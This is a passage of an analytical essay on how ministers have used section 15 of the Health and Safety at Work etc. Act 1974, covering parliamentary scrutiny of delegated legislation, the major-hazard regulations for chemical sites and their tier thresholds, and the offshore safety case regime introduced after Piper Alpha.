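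Limits in the parent Act are an imperfect safeguard. Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the Government Legal Department, pointed out that a government with a big majority can generally get Parliament to grant the powers it wants. Departments also tend to use wide powers once they have them. Tamara Finkelstein, then the senior official at the environment department, told the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee that civil servants will always ask whether a change is suitable for secondary legislation, because departments compete for parliamentary time. A power as broad as section 15 lets departments make regulations without seeking a new bill each time.

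The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee wanted the principal aspects of a policy to be in the Act, with only the detail of implementation left to ministers. Safety case regulations do badly on this test. For example, nobody may operate an offshore installation until a regulator has accepted its safety case. That rule looks like a principal aspect of policy, because it determines whether a business can exist, but it is not in the 1974 Act.

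The same committee objected to sub-delegation, in which ministers pass legislative power on to themselves or someone else, and thought it potentially worse than ordinary delegation. The offshore and railway safety case regimes of the 1990s raised a similar problem, although HSE does not make law in the usual sense when it accepts a safety case. The minister wrote a duty to follow the procedures in the safety case, the operator wrote the procedures, and Parliament saw only the duty. Approved codes of practice also raise this problem, because they affect the outcome of prosecutions but section 16 does not require HSE to put them before Parliament.

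The committees asked for tougher scrutiny of regulations made under "skeleton" Acts, which leave most of the policy to ministers. When the Lords debated the two reports in January 2023, an opposition spokesperson backed the call to reset the balance of power, as Parallel Parliament's *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023) records. The members who judged the 1974 bill could not have known what ministers would do with the Act decades later. This makes it harder to defend the Act's powers by saying that Parliament can judge each bill on its merits before it grants them, though a minister could reasonably say this of a new bill.

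The Hansard Society (2025), a research body that studies Parliament, told a Commons committee that better scrutiny of legislation, particularly delegated legislation, should be the committee's top priority for procedural reform. In April 2026 the Lords considered a trial of new arrangements for debating delegated legislation, which one peer feared could become "a way to shut down debate" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The new arrangements would make little difference to section 15 regulations, most of which take effect without a debate.

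Some powers get even less scrutiny than section 15. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* concerned a Home Office power to depart from the immigration rules by publishing concessions, without having to tell Parliament. The Home Office later agreed to notify Parliament, but the committee still called the scrutiny "unsatisfactory", according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions*.

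Brexit has also probably made section 15 more important. A 2023 Act let ministers rewrite many laws of European origin by regulations, but that power was due to lapse in June 2026. Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers* explained beforehand that many later changes would then need an Act of Parliament. Ministers can still use section 15 for safety rules that serve the 1974 Act's general purposes, including most of the rules for chemical sites.

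### The case for the 1974 design

Neither committee opposed delegation itself. *Democracy Denied?* quotes the committee's first report, from 1993, which accepted that Parliament could not scrutinise all the detail in statutory instruments if it were put in Acts instead. The Donoughmore Committee, which examined ministers' powers in 1932, also saw "definite advantages" in delegation. Delegation suits safety law especially well because the detail is technical and goes out of date, as the surviving rules on felt hats had shown.

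The general duties in sections 2 to 9 of the 1974 Act apply to a refinery or a railway without any regulations, and inspectors can enforce them. The Act is therefore also not a skeleton, the 1993 report's term for a bill whose real operation would be entirely by regulations. By contrast, the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee complained that the Agriculture Bill of 2018 lacked even an outline of the law that would replace the European farming regime. A defender of the 1974 Act can argue that Parliament settled the main policy, that employers must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and that a safety case is a way for an operator to show it has done so. This argument is persuasive for chemical sites, where the law does not require the regulator to accept the report, but less so where an operator cannot start work without acceptance.

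The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee argued that a bill is premature if the government introduces it before working out the detailed policy. That standard would be too strict for safety law. Parliament could not have settled the contents of an offshore safety case in 1974, fourteen years before Piper Alpha. It could have passed a separate Act after each disaster, but Robens and colleagues had found that this approach produced a patchwork of laws with large gaps.

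The Act has four main safeguards against misuse of the power, and they vary in strength. The first is the list of general purposes that regulations must serve. *Democracy Denied?* recommends explicit limits of this kind. The list rules out a great deal, but almost any rule about industrial danger will fall within it. When ministers wanted to go further for offshore installations and railways, they had to ask Parliament to add to the list, which gave members a chance to debate the aims of those regimes.

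Consultation is the second safeguard, and for technical rules it may be more useful than a parliamentary debate. Engineers, unions and operators are more likely than most members of Parliament to notice that a testing interval is wrong, and they can object while the text can still be changed. But they have no vote on the regulations, and neither HSE nor the minister has to follow their advice.

The third safeguard is that the proposal normally comes from HSE, an expert body whose board includes people ministers appointed after consulting employers and unions. This makes regulations less likely to be a minister's hasty reaction to events. A minister can still act without HSE's agreement, but must ask for its opinion first, and a public disagreement with the safety regulator would be politically awkward.

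The courts can review regulations in ways they cannot review an Act. They can quash regulations that serve none of the general purposes, and they take duties to consult seriously. In *Agricultural Training Board v Aylesbury Mushrooms*, a 1972 case under a different Act, a minister meant to consult the mushroom growers' association about an order setting up a training board for farming and related industries. His letter never arrived, and the court held that the order did not bind the association's members. However, judges will not normally consider whether a safety rule is wise, and phrases such as "appear to the Secretary of State to be appropriate" leave the choice of consultees largely to the minister.

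These safeguards mean that section 15 does not give ministers unlimited power, but critics can still object that ministers can create an entire licensing-style regime without a vote in either House. Parliament could meet that objection, and keep the rest of the design, by requiring the affirmative procedure for any regulations that make an operation unlawful without a regulator's acceptance. This would need only a short amendment to section 82, like the one Parliament made in 2015 for regulations on the self-employed.

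## Chemical sites: safety reports made under the Act as it stood

When ministers first required safety reports from chemical sites in 1984, they did not ask Parliament to widen the 1974 Act. Its general purposes already covered the workers on a site, the people living nearby and the control of dangerous substances. They covered damage to rivers and wildlife less well, but ministers could use a second power for that, in the European Communities Act 1972, which Parliament has since repealed.

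### From Flixborough to the 1984 regulations

On 1 June 1974, while the bill that became the 1974 Act was still before Parliament, a temporary pipe failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, and released a cloud of flammable vapour. The cloud exploded, destroying the plant, killing 28 workers and damaging a lot of property outside the site. The new Health and Safety Commission then set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. The committee proposed that operators of sites holding large amounts of dangerous substances should have to notify HSE, and that operators of the more hazardous sites should also have to assess the hazards in writing.

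Ministers put the first of these steps into law with the Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations 1982. Anyone holding more than a listed quantity of certain substances had to tell HSE what was on the site and how much.

The requirement for a written assessment came into law through a European directive. In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released dioxin over the surrounding area. This and other accidents of the 1970s led the European Community to adopt a directive on major accident hazards in 1982. A directive sets the result member states must achieve and leaves them to write their own law. Ministers could probably have required written assessments under section 15 without any directive, since the advisory committee had already proposed something similar.

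The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 were laid before Parliament on 18 December 1984. The same day Peter Bottomley, a junior employment minister, described them in a written answer in Hansard (1984). The regulations mainly affected larger chemical and petrochemical installations. Operators had to notify HSE of their activities, send it a written report, prepare an emergency plan for the site and tell people nearby what to do in an accident. County authorities had to plan for the effects outside the site.

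The report had to describe the dangerous substances, the installation and its surroundings, the management system, how a major accident could happen, and the measures to prevent or limit one. Bottomley called it a "safety case", but that term overstated what the report required. Barrell wrote in 1992 that operators were "merely required to give certain information" in these reports, while offshore operators, whose workers were isolated and exposed, would have to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate and get HSE's acceptance. HSE had no specific criteria for accepting or rejecting an onshore report and used internal guidelines to assess it. The site could keep running while HSE asked for more information.

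Ministers replaced the 1984 regulations in 1999 to implement a second Seveso directive. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* required the operator of a new site with large enough quantities of dangerous substances to send in a safety report "within a reasonable period of time" before construction began. The operator could not start building or operating until it had received the regulator's conclusions. An environment agency became joint regulator with HSE. The 2015 regulations implement a third directive and keep most of this structure.

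### Why the regulations rest on two powers

Section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972 allowed a designated minister to make regulations to implement European obligations. Ministers cited it together with section 15 of the 1974 Act when they made the major-hazard regulations of 1984, 1999 and 2015, and when they amended the list of substances in *The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1988*. Neither the recitals nor the explanatory notes show which power supports which duty, so this can only be inferred.

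Environmental protection is the part of the regulations most likely to have needed the 1972 Act. Bottomley told the Commons that the 1984 regulations would protect "both people and the environment". The 1974 Act's general purposes then included controlling noxious emissions into the air, so section 15 might have supported rules about a toxic cloud. By 2015 that purpose no longer applied in England and Wales, so the regulations made that year probably relied more on the 1972 Act.

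The words "to the extent they would not otherwise do so" in the enforcement clause of the 2015 regulations also suggest that the drafter thought some duties lay outside section 15. The Environment Agency's enforcement policy, *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences* (2026), similarly describes the regulations as "treated as" health and safety regulations. It adds that HSE, or ONR on nuclear sites, normally leads on issues concerning people's health and safety.

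The 1972 Act also supported two duties in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* that have little to do with workplace safety in Great Britain. As first made, the regulations required the regulator to report certain accidents to the European Commission and to warn other member states of accidents whose effects might cross a border. They also classified substances by reference to a European regulation, parts of which applied as amended from time to time. The recital links the use of those amended versions to the 1972 Act.

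Using the 1972 Act limited the penalties ministers could set. Regulations under it could not create an offence carrying more than three months' imprisonment on summary conviction, although a magistrates' court in England and Wales could give six months for breaching ordinary health and safety regulations. The 2015 regulations set the maximum in those courts at three months. The lower limit probably explains why ministers also cited section 15(6)(d) of the 1974 Act, which allows regulations to restrict punishments.

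Section 15 provided the duties to protect people and a direct link to the 1974 Act's inspectors, notices and offences. It also brought in the Act's consultation procedure, which section 2(2) did not require. In 1999 ministers also wanted to use section 15 to stop some old petroleum rules from applying to sites under the new regime.

Ministers did not need the 1972 Act when they were not implementing European law. They made *The Control of Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 2009* under the 1974 Act alone, using its power to set fees. For the main regulations, the 1972 Act supplied some of the power that comes in other industries from a provision extending the 1974 Act's purposes. Parliament never widened those purposes for chemical sites, but the regime also protects the environment, and ministers may not have been able to achieve that under section 15 alone.

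### What an operator must do under the 2015 regulations

The 2015 regulations divide sites into a lower tier and an upper tier by the amount of dangerous substances present. Operators in both tiers must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. They must also notify the regulator and write a major accident prevention policy. They must put the policy into effect through a safety management system, which must cover matters such as training, maintenance and alarms.

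Only upper-tier operators must write a safety report. The report must demonstrate that the policy and the management system are in effect, and that the operator has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. It must also show that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant are adequately safe and reliable, and that the site has an emergency plan. It must contain enough information for decisions about new development nearby, although the controls on that development are in planning law. These requirements go well beyond those for the 1984 report, and make the safety report much closer to an offshore safety case.

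The operator must review the report at least every five years, and also after a major accident, when new knowledge justifies it, or before a modification that could significantly affect the hazards. The operator must test its emergency plan at least every three years. The local authority normally has to prepare a separate plan for the area outside the site, using information from the operator.

The regulator must examine the report and, within a reasonable period, either send the operator its conclusions or prohibit operation. It must prohibit operation of all or part of a site if the measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient", and may do so if the operator has missed a deadline for a report or other required information. The operator can appeal against a prohibition to an employment tribunal, as it can against an ordinary prohibition notice.

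Many reports will be neither good nor seriously deficient. Suppose a company plans a new chlorine works and the regulator concludes that the report's analysis of pipe failures is thin. The company can start construction once it has received those conclusions. The regulator can press for improvements and an inspector can serve an improvement notice, but only an acceptance regime would make the company wait until the regulator was satisfied. An existing site is in an even stronger position, since it can normally keep operating while the regulator reads its report.

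This puts more weight on inspection. The regulator must have a programme of routine inspections for all sites, whether or not it has received a report. Among other things, inspectors must check that the report adequately reflects conditions at the site. After an inspection, the regulator has four months to tell the operator its conclusions and what action it requires. If it finds an important breach, it must inspect again within six months. It must also identify groups of sites where an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious, and the operators in each group must exchange information.

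### Three sites and the toxicity threshold

Schedule 1 to the 2015 regulations gives two qualifying quantities for most substances or classes of substance. For "acute toxic category 1", the class with the highest acute toxicity, the quantities are 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper tier. A site that has exactly the qualifying quantity for a tier is in that tier.

| Amount of category 1 substance | Comparison | Tier | Safety report |
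|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | Below 5 | Neither, on this substance alone | No |
| 12 tonnes | At least 5 but below 20 | Lower | No |
| 25 tonnes | At least 20 | Upper | Yes |

A site has to count the largest amount that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. If the first site usually holds 3 tonnes but takes a delivery of another 4 tonnes before using the first 3, it has to count 7 tonnes, which puts it in the lower tier.

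An operator cannot avoid the regulations by keeping a little of many different substances, because there is a rule for adding them up. It divides the amount of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds the results. If the total is 1 or more, the site is in the tier. Suppose the site with 3 tonnes also holds 25 tonnes of substances in the next toxicity class, for which the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes:

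- Lower tier: 3/5 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier.
- Upper tier: 3/20 + 25/200 = 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.275, so it is well short of the upper tier.

The site with 12 tonnes would need another 80 tonnes from that class to reach the upper tier, since 12/20 + 80/200 = 1. The operator does the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, so a tank of diesel does not count towards the total for toxicity. The operator can ignore a substance if the amount is no more than 2% of the threshold (100 kilograms for a threshold of 5 tonnes) and it is located where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

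Some substances have their own thresholds, which replace those for their class. The thresholds for phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make plastics, are 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes. If the 3 tonnes at the first site were phosgene, the site would be in the upper tier and need a safety report.

### How the thresholds can change

Because these figures are in a schedule to regulations, a minister can change them with further regulations under section 15, using the negative procedure.

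In December 1984, about two weeks before ministers laid the original regulations, a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The 1984 regulations required a safety report from sites with at least 1 tonne of the chemical. The 1988 amendments, which implemented a directive of the previous year, cut this threshold to 150 kilograms. They also cut the thresholds for chlorine from 50 tonnes to 25 and for sulphur dioxide from 1,000 tonnes to 250, but raised the threshold for certain cobalt and nickel powders from 100 kilograms to 1 tonne. The 2015 schedule still has 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate and 25 tonnes as the upper-tier threshold for chlorine.

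While Britain was a member of the European Union, ministers could set stricter thresholds than the directive's but not looser ones. That limit no longer applies, so a minister could use section 15 to raise the lower threshold for the most toxic class from 5 tonnes to 15, which would remove a site holding 12 tonnes from the regime. Section 1(2) would not prevent this, because its aim of maintaining or improving standards applies only when regulations replace older enactments. The practical obstacles would be consultation, public opinion and possible annulment.

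A site can also change tier when its substances are reclassified, even if the thresholds stay the same. For example, if officials move a chemical from the second toxicity class to the first, a site with 25 tonnes of it goes from below the second class's lower threshold of 50 tonnes to above the first class's upper threshold of 20 tonnes. In such cases, the 2015 regulations give the operator one year to notify the regulator and two years to send a safety report.

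In Great Britain, HSE recommends these classifications and the Secretary of State decides whether to accept them. *The Chemicals (Health and Safety) (Amendment, Consequential and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* changed the procedure from May 2026 and created a fast track for proposals from the European Union and other places with comparable systems. HSE publishes a technical report on the proposal and, if it favours a change, has 12 months to send a recommendation. The Secretary of State then has three months to decide, and HSE has one month to update the official list. None of this requires a statutory instrument, so a new classification can bring a site into the upper tier without Parliament seeing any legislation.

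### What Brexit left for section 15

The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 kept existing regulations in force even though it repealed the 1972 Act. It also gave ministers a temporary power to correct provisions that would no longer work after Brexit. The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health and Safety (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2018* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2018) described the corrections to the major-hazard regime. Ministers replaced the detailed duty to report accidents to the European Commission with a looser duty to inform international organisations. They also changed references to other "member states" to "countries" where the duties still made sense, because Britain remained party to a United Nations convention on cross-border industrial accidents. The department said it was not changing policy, and the tiers, safety reports and prohibition powers remained in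 place.

Existing environmental duties therefore remain in force, but ministers can no longer use the 1972 Act to add to them. Section 15 of the 1974 Act is still adequate for most rules on chemical sites, since nearly any fire, explosion or toxic release that harms the environment can also harm people. Ministers used it, with the Act's supplementary powers, to make *The Ammonium Nitrate Materials (High Nitrogen Content) Safety (Amendment) Regulations 2022*, which concern a fertiliser ingredient that can explode. A careful department would probably also cite an environmental statute for a rule that protected only a river.

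The government's Retained EU Law Bill of 2022 put the whole regime at risk, because it would have ended most regulations of European origin at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to save them. The British Occupational Hygiene Society's *Asbestos REUL Table* (2023) lists the 2015 regulations as retained EU law. In May 2023 ministers replaced the general deadline with a list of particular laws to repeal, which did not include the major-hazard regulations.

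The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 instead gave ministers new powers over such laws. Section 14, which expired on 23 June 2026, allowed them to revoke and replace regulations of European origin, as long as the overall effect in the subject area did not increase the regulatory burden. That made it better suited to relaxing the rules for chemical sites than to tightening them. Section 15 of the 2023 Act (unrelated to section 15 of the 1974 Act) has no expiry date and allows ministers to update these laws for changes in technology or scientific understanding. If research showed that a substance was more harmful to rivers than previously thought, a minister could probably use section 15 to lower its threshold.

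Ministers used section 14 of the 2023 Act shortly before that section expired, but not to change the major-hazard regulations. HSE's *The law for chemicals regulation is changing* (2026) lists the three regimes they did change, which cover biocides, classification and labelling, and the export and import of hazardous chemicals. HSE had consulted on reforms to chemicals law between June and August 2025. The resulting regulations created the fast track for classifications, so their main effect on chemical sites is likely to be indirect. Both Houses had to approve them because ministers made them under the 2023 Act, whereas regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act do not need that approval.

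HSE also raised the hourly rate it charges operators for work on these sites from £212 to £218 on 1 April 2026, according to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The 2015 regulations require operators to pay fees and limit those fees to the costs that the regulators reasonably incur, but they do not set an hourly rate, so HSE could make the increase with a minister's approval and without new regulations.

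## Offshore installations and gas networks: widening the Act's purposes in 1992

Offshore oil and gas installations had their own safety Act before the 1974 Act. Ministers could write new offshore rules under section 15 of the 1974 Act, but could not use it to repeal the older Act or its regulations, because these were not among the "existing statutory provisions". The Offshore Safety Act 1992 removed this obstacle. It also added purposes relating to offshore installations and gas to the 1974 Act's general purposes.

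### Offshore law before Piper Alpha

In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea and 13 men died. The inquiry's findings led to the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971. According to Barrell, this Act created the post of offshore installation manager, whose powers and responsibilities resembled those of a ship's master. Over the next two decades ministers added about a dozen sets of regulations on subjects such as construction, fire-fighting equipment, life-saving appliances and well control. Oil exploration licences also contained standard clauses on health and safety.

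The Department of Energy enforced these rules and issued the licences. An Order in Council of 1977 had applied the 1974 Act offshore, but the department's inspectors enforced it there on behalf of the health and safety authorities. Section 84(5) of the Act prevented inspectors from bringing prosecutions for offences outside Great Britain. The 1984 regulations for chemical sites did not apply offshore, so no operator had to write a safety report for a platform, however much oil and gas it handled.

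### The disaster and Lord Cullen's report

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform north-east of Aberdeen. The explosion started an oil fire, and the heat burst gas pipelines that connected the platform to neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 men, many of them overcome by smoke in the accommodation block while waiting to be evacuated.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry took more than two years. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all at once. Viscount Ullswater, a junior employment minister, told the Lords that the proposed legislation had two main elements (Hansard, 1991). First, regulations should require the operator of every installation, fixed or mobile, to submit a safety case to HSE for acceptance. Second, new "goal-setting" regulations should progressively replace the existing offshore rules.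 These would state the objective, such as protecting people from fire, and let the operator choose the measures.

Cullen also wanted a single regulator for offshore safety. On 1 April 1991 the government moved responsibility from the energy secretary to the employment secretary, and HSE took on the work through a new offshore division. The division started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, and Barrell hoped to reach about 400 by April 1994. Its budget was to rise from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. Ministers made the transfer of responsibility administratively, so for the first year HSE enforced offshore law under an agency agreement with the employment department.

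### What the Offshore Safety Act 1992 changed

The Act became law on 6 March 1992. Section 1(1) of the *Offshore Safety Act 1992* added four general purposes to the 1974 Act:

- securing the safety, health and welfare of people on offshore installations or engaged on pipeline works
- securing the safety of the installations and preventing accidents on or near them
- securing the proper construction and safe operation of pipelines and preventing damage to them
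- securing the safe dismantling, removal and disposal of installations and pipelines.

The offshore purposes added in 1992 go further than the original ones in two ways. They cover the installation itself, so a minister can make rules to keep an unmanned platform standing without having to show that its collapse would hurt somebody. They also cover everyone on board in the same terms. The original purposes covered a worker on shift as a person at work, but a worker asleep in a cabin probably came under the separate purpose of protecting other people from work activities.

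Section 1 also made the older offshore laws "existing statutory provisions" under the 1974 Act. These laws included the whole of the 1971 Act, parts of the Petroleum and Submarine Pipe-lines Act 1975 and the Petroleum Act 1987, and the regulations made under all three. HSE could now enforce them in its own right, using the 1974 Act's notices and offences.

Section 1(2) also gave ministers two powers when making regulations under section 15. They could repeal or modify the older laws (paragraph (a)), and they could include anything that those laws would have allowed them to put in regulations (paragraph (b)). Paragraph (b) meant that ministers did not lose any scope to regulate when they repealed an old regulation-making power, because they could make the same provisions under section 15. Parliament has kept the list of older laws up to date, and the current text of the *Offshore Safety Act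 1992* refers to the Petroleum Act 1998 in place of the 1975 Act.

Section 3 separated oil licensing from safety. It ended the safety clauses in licences and allowed the energy secretary to carry out licensing functions "without regard to safety considerations". The intention was for HSE alone to judge safety, and for a licence to have no bearing on its judgement. Section 3 also repealed the bar on inspectors prosecuting offences outside Great Britain.

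Section 4 raised penalties, mostly for every industry and not just for offshore work. Ullswater told the Lords that the average fine in HSE's cases had been £732 in 1989–90. The Act let magistrates impose fines of up to £20,000 for breaches of the main general duties. Defying a prohibition notice could already lead to two years in prison, and the Act extended that maximum to improvement notices. It also allowed regulations made for the new offshore purposes to carry up to two years' imprisonment. Ullswater's reason was that breaking certain rules offshore could endanger the whole installation and everyone on it. (Parliament later moved the maximum penalties into Schedule 3A to the 1974 Act.)

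### Whether safety cases needed the new Act

Ullswater said the Bill that became the 1992 Act would prepare for the reform of existing offshore law, which he called "the second of these main legislative tasks", and would not by itself alter the existing regime. He did not describe it as a way to let ministers require safety cases. The Health and Safety Commission was already working on the safety case regulations as its first priority and planned to consult on them in the new year.

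The main duty, not to operate a platform without an accepted safety case, could probably have rested on the 1974 Act as it stood. The duty mainly protects the people on the platform, and the Act's original purposes covered people at work and others put at risk by that work. An Order in Council had already applied the Act offshore, and ministers had used section 15 to make offshore rules, notably in the Diving Operations at Work Regulations 1981.

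Other parts of the regime are harder to fit under the Act as it stood before its purposes were widened. The safety case regulations of 1992 also amended the 1989 rules on offshore safety representatives, which ministers had made under the 1971 Act. Regulations under section 15 could not amend those rules until they became existing statutory provisions, though Ullswater accepted that the 1971 Act's own powers could still be used instead. The 1992 regulations also covered the abandonment of fixed installations. The Act's original purposes would have covered the protection of the workers dismantling an installation, but might not have covered a rule about the state of what they left behind.

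Later recitals are only limited evidence of whether regulations needed the 1992 Act. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* cite section 1(2) of that Act, perhaps because they too amended the 1989 rules. But the new purposes in section 1(1) take effect by changing the meaning of section 15(1) of the 1974 Act, so a minister can rely on them while citing only section 15(1).

Ministers could probably have required safety cases without the 1992 Act, but the system would have been messier. New duties under section 15 of the 1974 Act would have existed alongside old regulations that HSE could enforce only as an agent, and inspectors could not have prosecuted breaches of the new duties beyond British territory. Parliament passed the 1992 Act in March and ministers made the regulations that November, but this order does not show that every part of the regulations depended on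 the Act.

### The complaint that the Bill only enabled

The 1992 Act does not mention safety cases. Members of both Houses supported its provisions, but some objected that it contained too little.

When the Lords considered the Bill in committee, Lord McCarthy, for the opposition, opposed clause 1 in protest that the Bill left out Cullen's recommendations on the workforce, including protection for safety representatives whose employers victimised them and training at the operator's expense. Lord Rochester supported him. Ullswater replied that removing clause 1 would wreck the Bill, which was "an enabling measure confined to health and safety", and that the government would deal with victimisation in employment law when it had a suitable bill. According to Hansard, McCarthy responded that "God did not decide that it should be an enabling Bill; the Government decided", but he did not force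 a vote.

The argument resumed in the Commons on 10 February 1992 (Hansard, 1992). Michael Howard, the employment secretary, said that Cullen himself had wanted many of his recommendations introduced by regulations, and that reform of the existing law needed full study and wide consultation. He also feared that amendments on all sorts of employment issues would delay a Bill covering employment. Robert Hughes, a Labour member from Aberdeen, answered that the government controlled the Bill's title and scope and that the opposition would not hold it up. Another member, Malcolm Bruce, described a worker whose safety complaint HSE had upheld and who could no longer find a job in the North Sea.

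Howard's argument for leaving safety cases to regulations was stronger than his argument for delaying protection against victimisation. The contents of a safety case are technical, and the Commission had not yet published its draft. Protection from dismissal is a short rule that needed no engineering study, and it belongs to employment law, so section 15 was a poor tool for it. Parliament passed a separate Act on the subject in March 1992, the same month as the Offshore Safety Act, which suggests that McCarthy was right to call the omission a choice. He was not asking for the safety case regime itself to be in the Bill, and nobody in these exchanges seems to have pressed for that.

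### The safety case regulations of 1992

The Commission published its draft in February 1992 and had received more than 100 responses by May. Ministers made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* on 16 November, and most of them came into force on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until November 1993 to submit a safety case and until November 1995 to have it accepted.

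The operator had to submit the safety case for a fixed installation, and the owner had to do so for a mobile one, such as a drilling rig. The regulations required documents at several stages:

- when the operator of a fixed installation was designing it
- before a fixed installation began operating
- before a mobile installation began operating in British waters
- before two or more installations worked together in a "combined operation", for instance when a rig drilled a well beside a platform
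- before the operator abandoned a fixed installation.

Barrell explained that these stages would let HSE raise problems before the company made decisions it could not reverse. Moving the accommodation block away from the gas compressors is much cheaper on a drawing than on a finished platform.

The schedules to *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* list what each safety case had to contain. For an operating platform, the contents included scale diagrams of the structure and plant, the largest number of people expected on board, the equipment for controlling wells, and any pipeline that could cause a major accident. The operator also had to describe how it would detect fire and gas and protect people from them, and state the performance standards it had set.

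Industry particularly criticised two requirements, the temporary refuge and quantified risk assessment. A temporary refuge is where people can shelter until they can escape. Some companies thought HSE had designed this requirement for large platforms like Piper Alpha and was applying it too rigidly to small or unmanned ones. Barrell replied that each operator would decide what refuge its installation needed and show that it was adequate, but that some minimum standards would remain. Quantified risk assessment estimates how likely accidents are and how many people they would harm. Barrell agreed that operators should not apply it mechanically or treat it as a substitute for engineering judgement.

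### Why HSE insisted on acceptance

Some of those consulted objected that formal acceptance went further than the 1984 rules for chemical sites. Barrell gave three reasons for it. The first was that Cullen's recommendations 8 and 9 said the regulator must accept safety cases as well as receive them.

Barrell also thought it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration of safety, which the 1984 rules had not done, and then not say whether it succeeded. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a regulator can judge a demonstration without making its approval a condition of operating. The larger chemical sites now have to provide a demonstration too, and their reports still do not need formal acceptance.

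The third reason was that offshore workers are especially vulnerable. They live beside the hazard, a fire can spread quickly through the whole installation, and they cannot escape on foot. This is the best of the three arguments, because it explains why HSE should settle any doubts before people go on board. At a chemical works, inspectors can more easily press for improvements while the site is running, although people living nearby might reasonably want the same assurance as offshore workers.

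Managers may also mistake the regulator's acceptance for proof that the platform is safe. Barrell stressed that responsibility stayed with the operators and that the safety case was primarily a way for them to understand their own risks. The regulations supported this by requiring operators to follow the procedures they had described, so their duties continued after acceptance.

### Repealing parts of Acts by regulation

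Ministers used the new repeal power in July 1993. *The Offshore Safety (Repeals and Modifications) Regulations 1993* removed the powers in the 1971 Act to make regulations on registering installations, construction and surveys, and safety generally. The Regulations also repealed provisions of the 1975 and 1987 Acts. Ministers laid the instrument before Parliament on 27 July, and it came into force on 23 August without either House having to vote for it.

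This changed very little on a platform. The instrument removed powers to make rules but kept the existing rules in force, with most of their references to the Secretary of State to be read as references to HSE. Over the next three years, new goal-setting regulations replaced many of the old rules. The *Offshore Installations and Pipeline Works (Management and Administration) Regulations 1995* covered matters such as permits to work and helicopter operations, and the *Offshore Installations (Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response) Regulations 1995* covered fires and evacuation. The *Offshore Installations and Wells (Design and Construction, etc.) Regulations 1996* covered the soundness of structures and wells.

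The recitals of all three sets of regulations cite powers in the 1974 Act and do not mention the 1992 Act. However, they cite section 15(3)(a), the power to repeal or modify existing statutory provisions, and the older offshore rules counted as existing statutory provisions only because of the 1992 Act.

Ullswater had promised the Lords that the safety clauses in oil licences would remain until both the safety case regulations and the goal-setting regime were in place. But ministers ended those clauses on 30 November 1993, when safety cases were compulsory but the main goal-setting regulations were still more than a year away. The older detailed regulations continued to apply in the meantime.

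### The replacements of 2005 and 2015

Ministers replaced the 1992 regulations in 2005 and made another set for most offshore waters in 2015, without needing a new Act either time.

| | 1992 regulations | 2005 regulations | 2015 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of a new production platform | Safety case | Design notification | Design notification |
| Combined operations | Accepted safety case | Notification | Notification |
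| Environmental damage can be a major accident | No | No | Yes |
| Who accepts the safety case | HSE | HSE | HSE and the energy secretary jointly, or HSE alone for carbon storage and hydrogen |
| Where the regulations apply now | Nowhere (revoked) | Internal waters, such as estuaries | Territorial sea and continental shelf |

The 2005 regulations reduced the paperwork. Operators no longer had to resubmit a safety case every three years, but they had to review it thoroughly at least every five years, or when HSE told them to, and send HSE a summary. An operator had to submit the safety case for a new production installation at least six months before starting, and an owner had to give three months' notice before moving a drilling rig into place. HSE could shorten either period. The company holding the oil licence also had to make sure that any operator it appointed could do the job.

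In *New Safety Case Regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, the law firm CMS noted other changes. The 2005 regulations introduced a right of appeal to the Secretary of State. They also required operators to show that they would control major risks well enough to comply with safety law, whereas the 1992 regulations had required them to show that those risks were as low as reasonably practicable. CMS thought the old standard would remain in practice, except where the law was stricter.

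*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* implemented a European directive that followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Ministers therefore cited the European Communities Act 1972 as well as the 1974 and 1992 Acts when they made the regulations. A major accident now includes a serious environmental incident caused by, for example, a fire or a loss of well control. When deciding whether an event counts as a major accident, operators must treat a normally unattended platform as though people were on it.

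The directive also partly reversed the separation Cullen had wanted. The minister responsible for energy became part of the "competent authority" that accepts safety cases, mainly to deal with environmental matters. HSE remains the specialist on people's safety and still lists both the older safety case regulations and the 2015 ones as current law.

### Carbon storage and hydrogen in 2026

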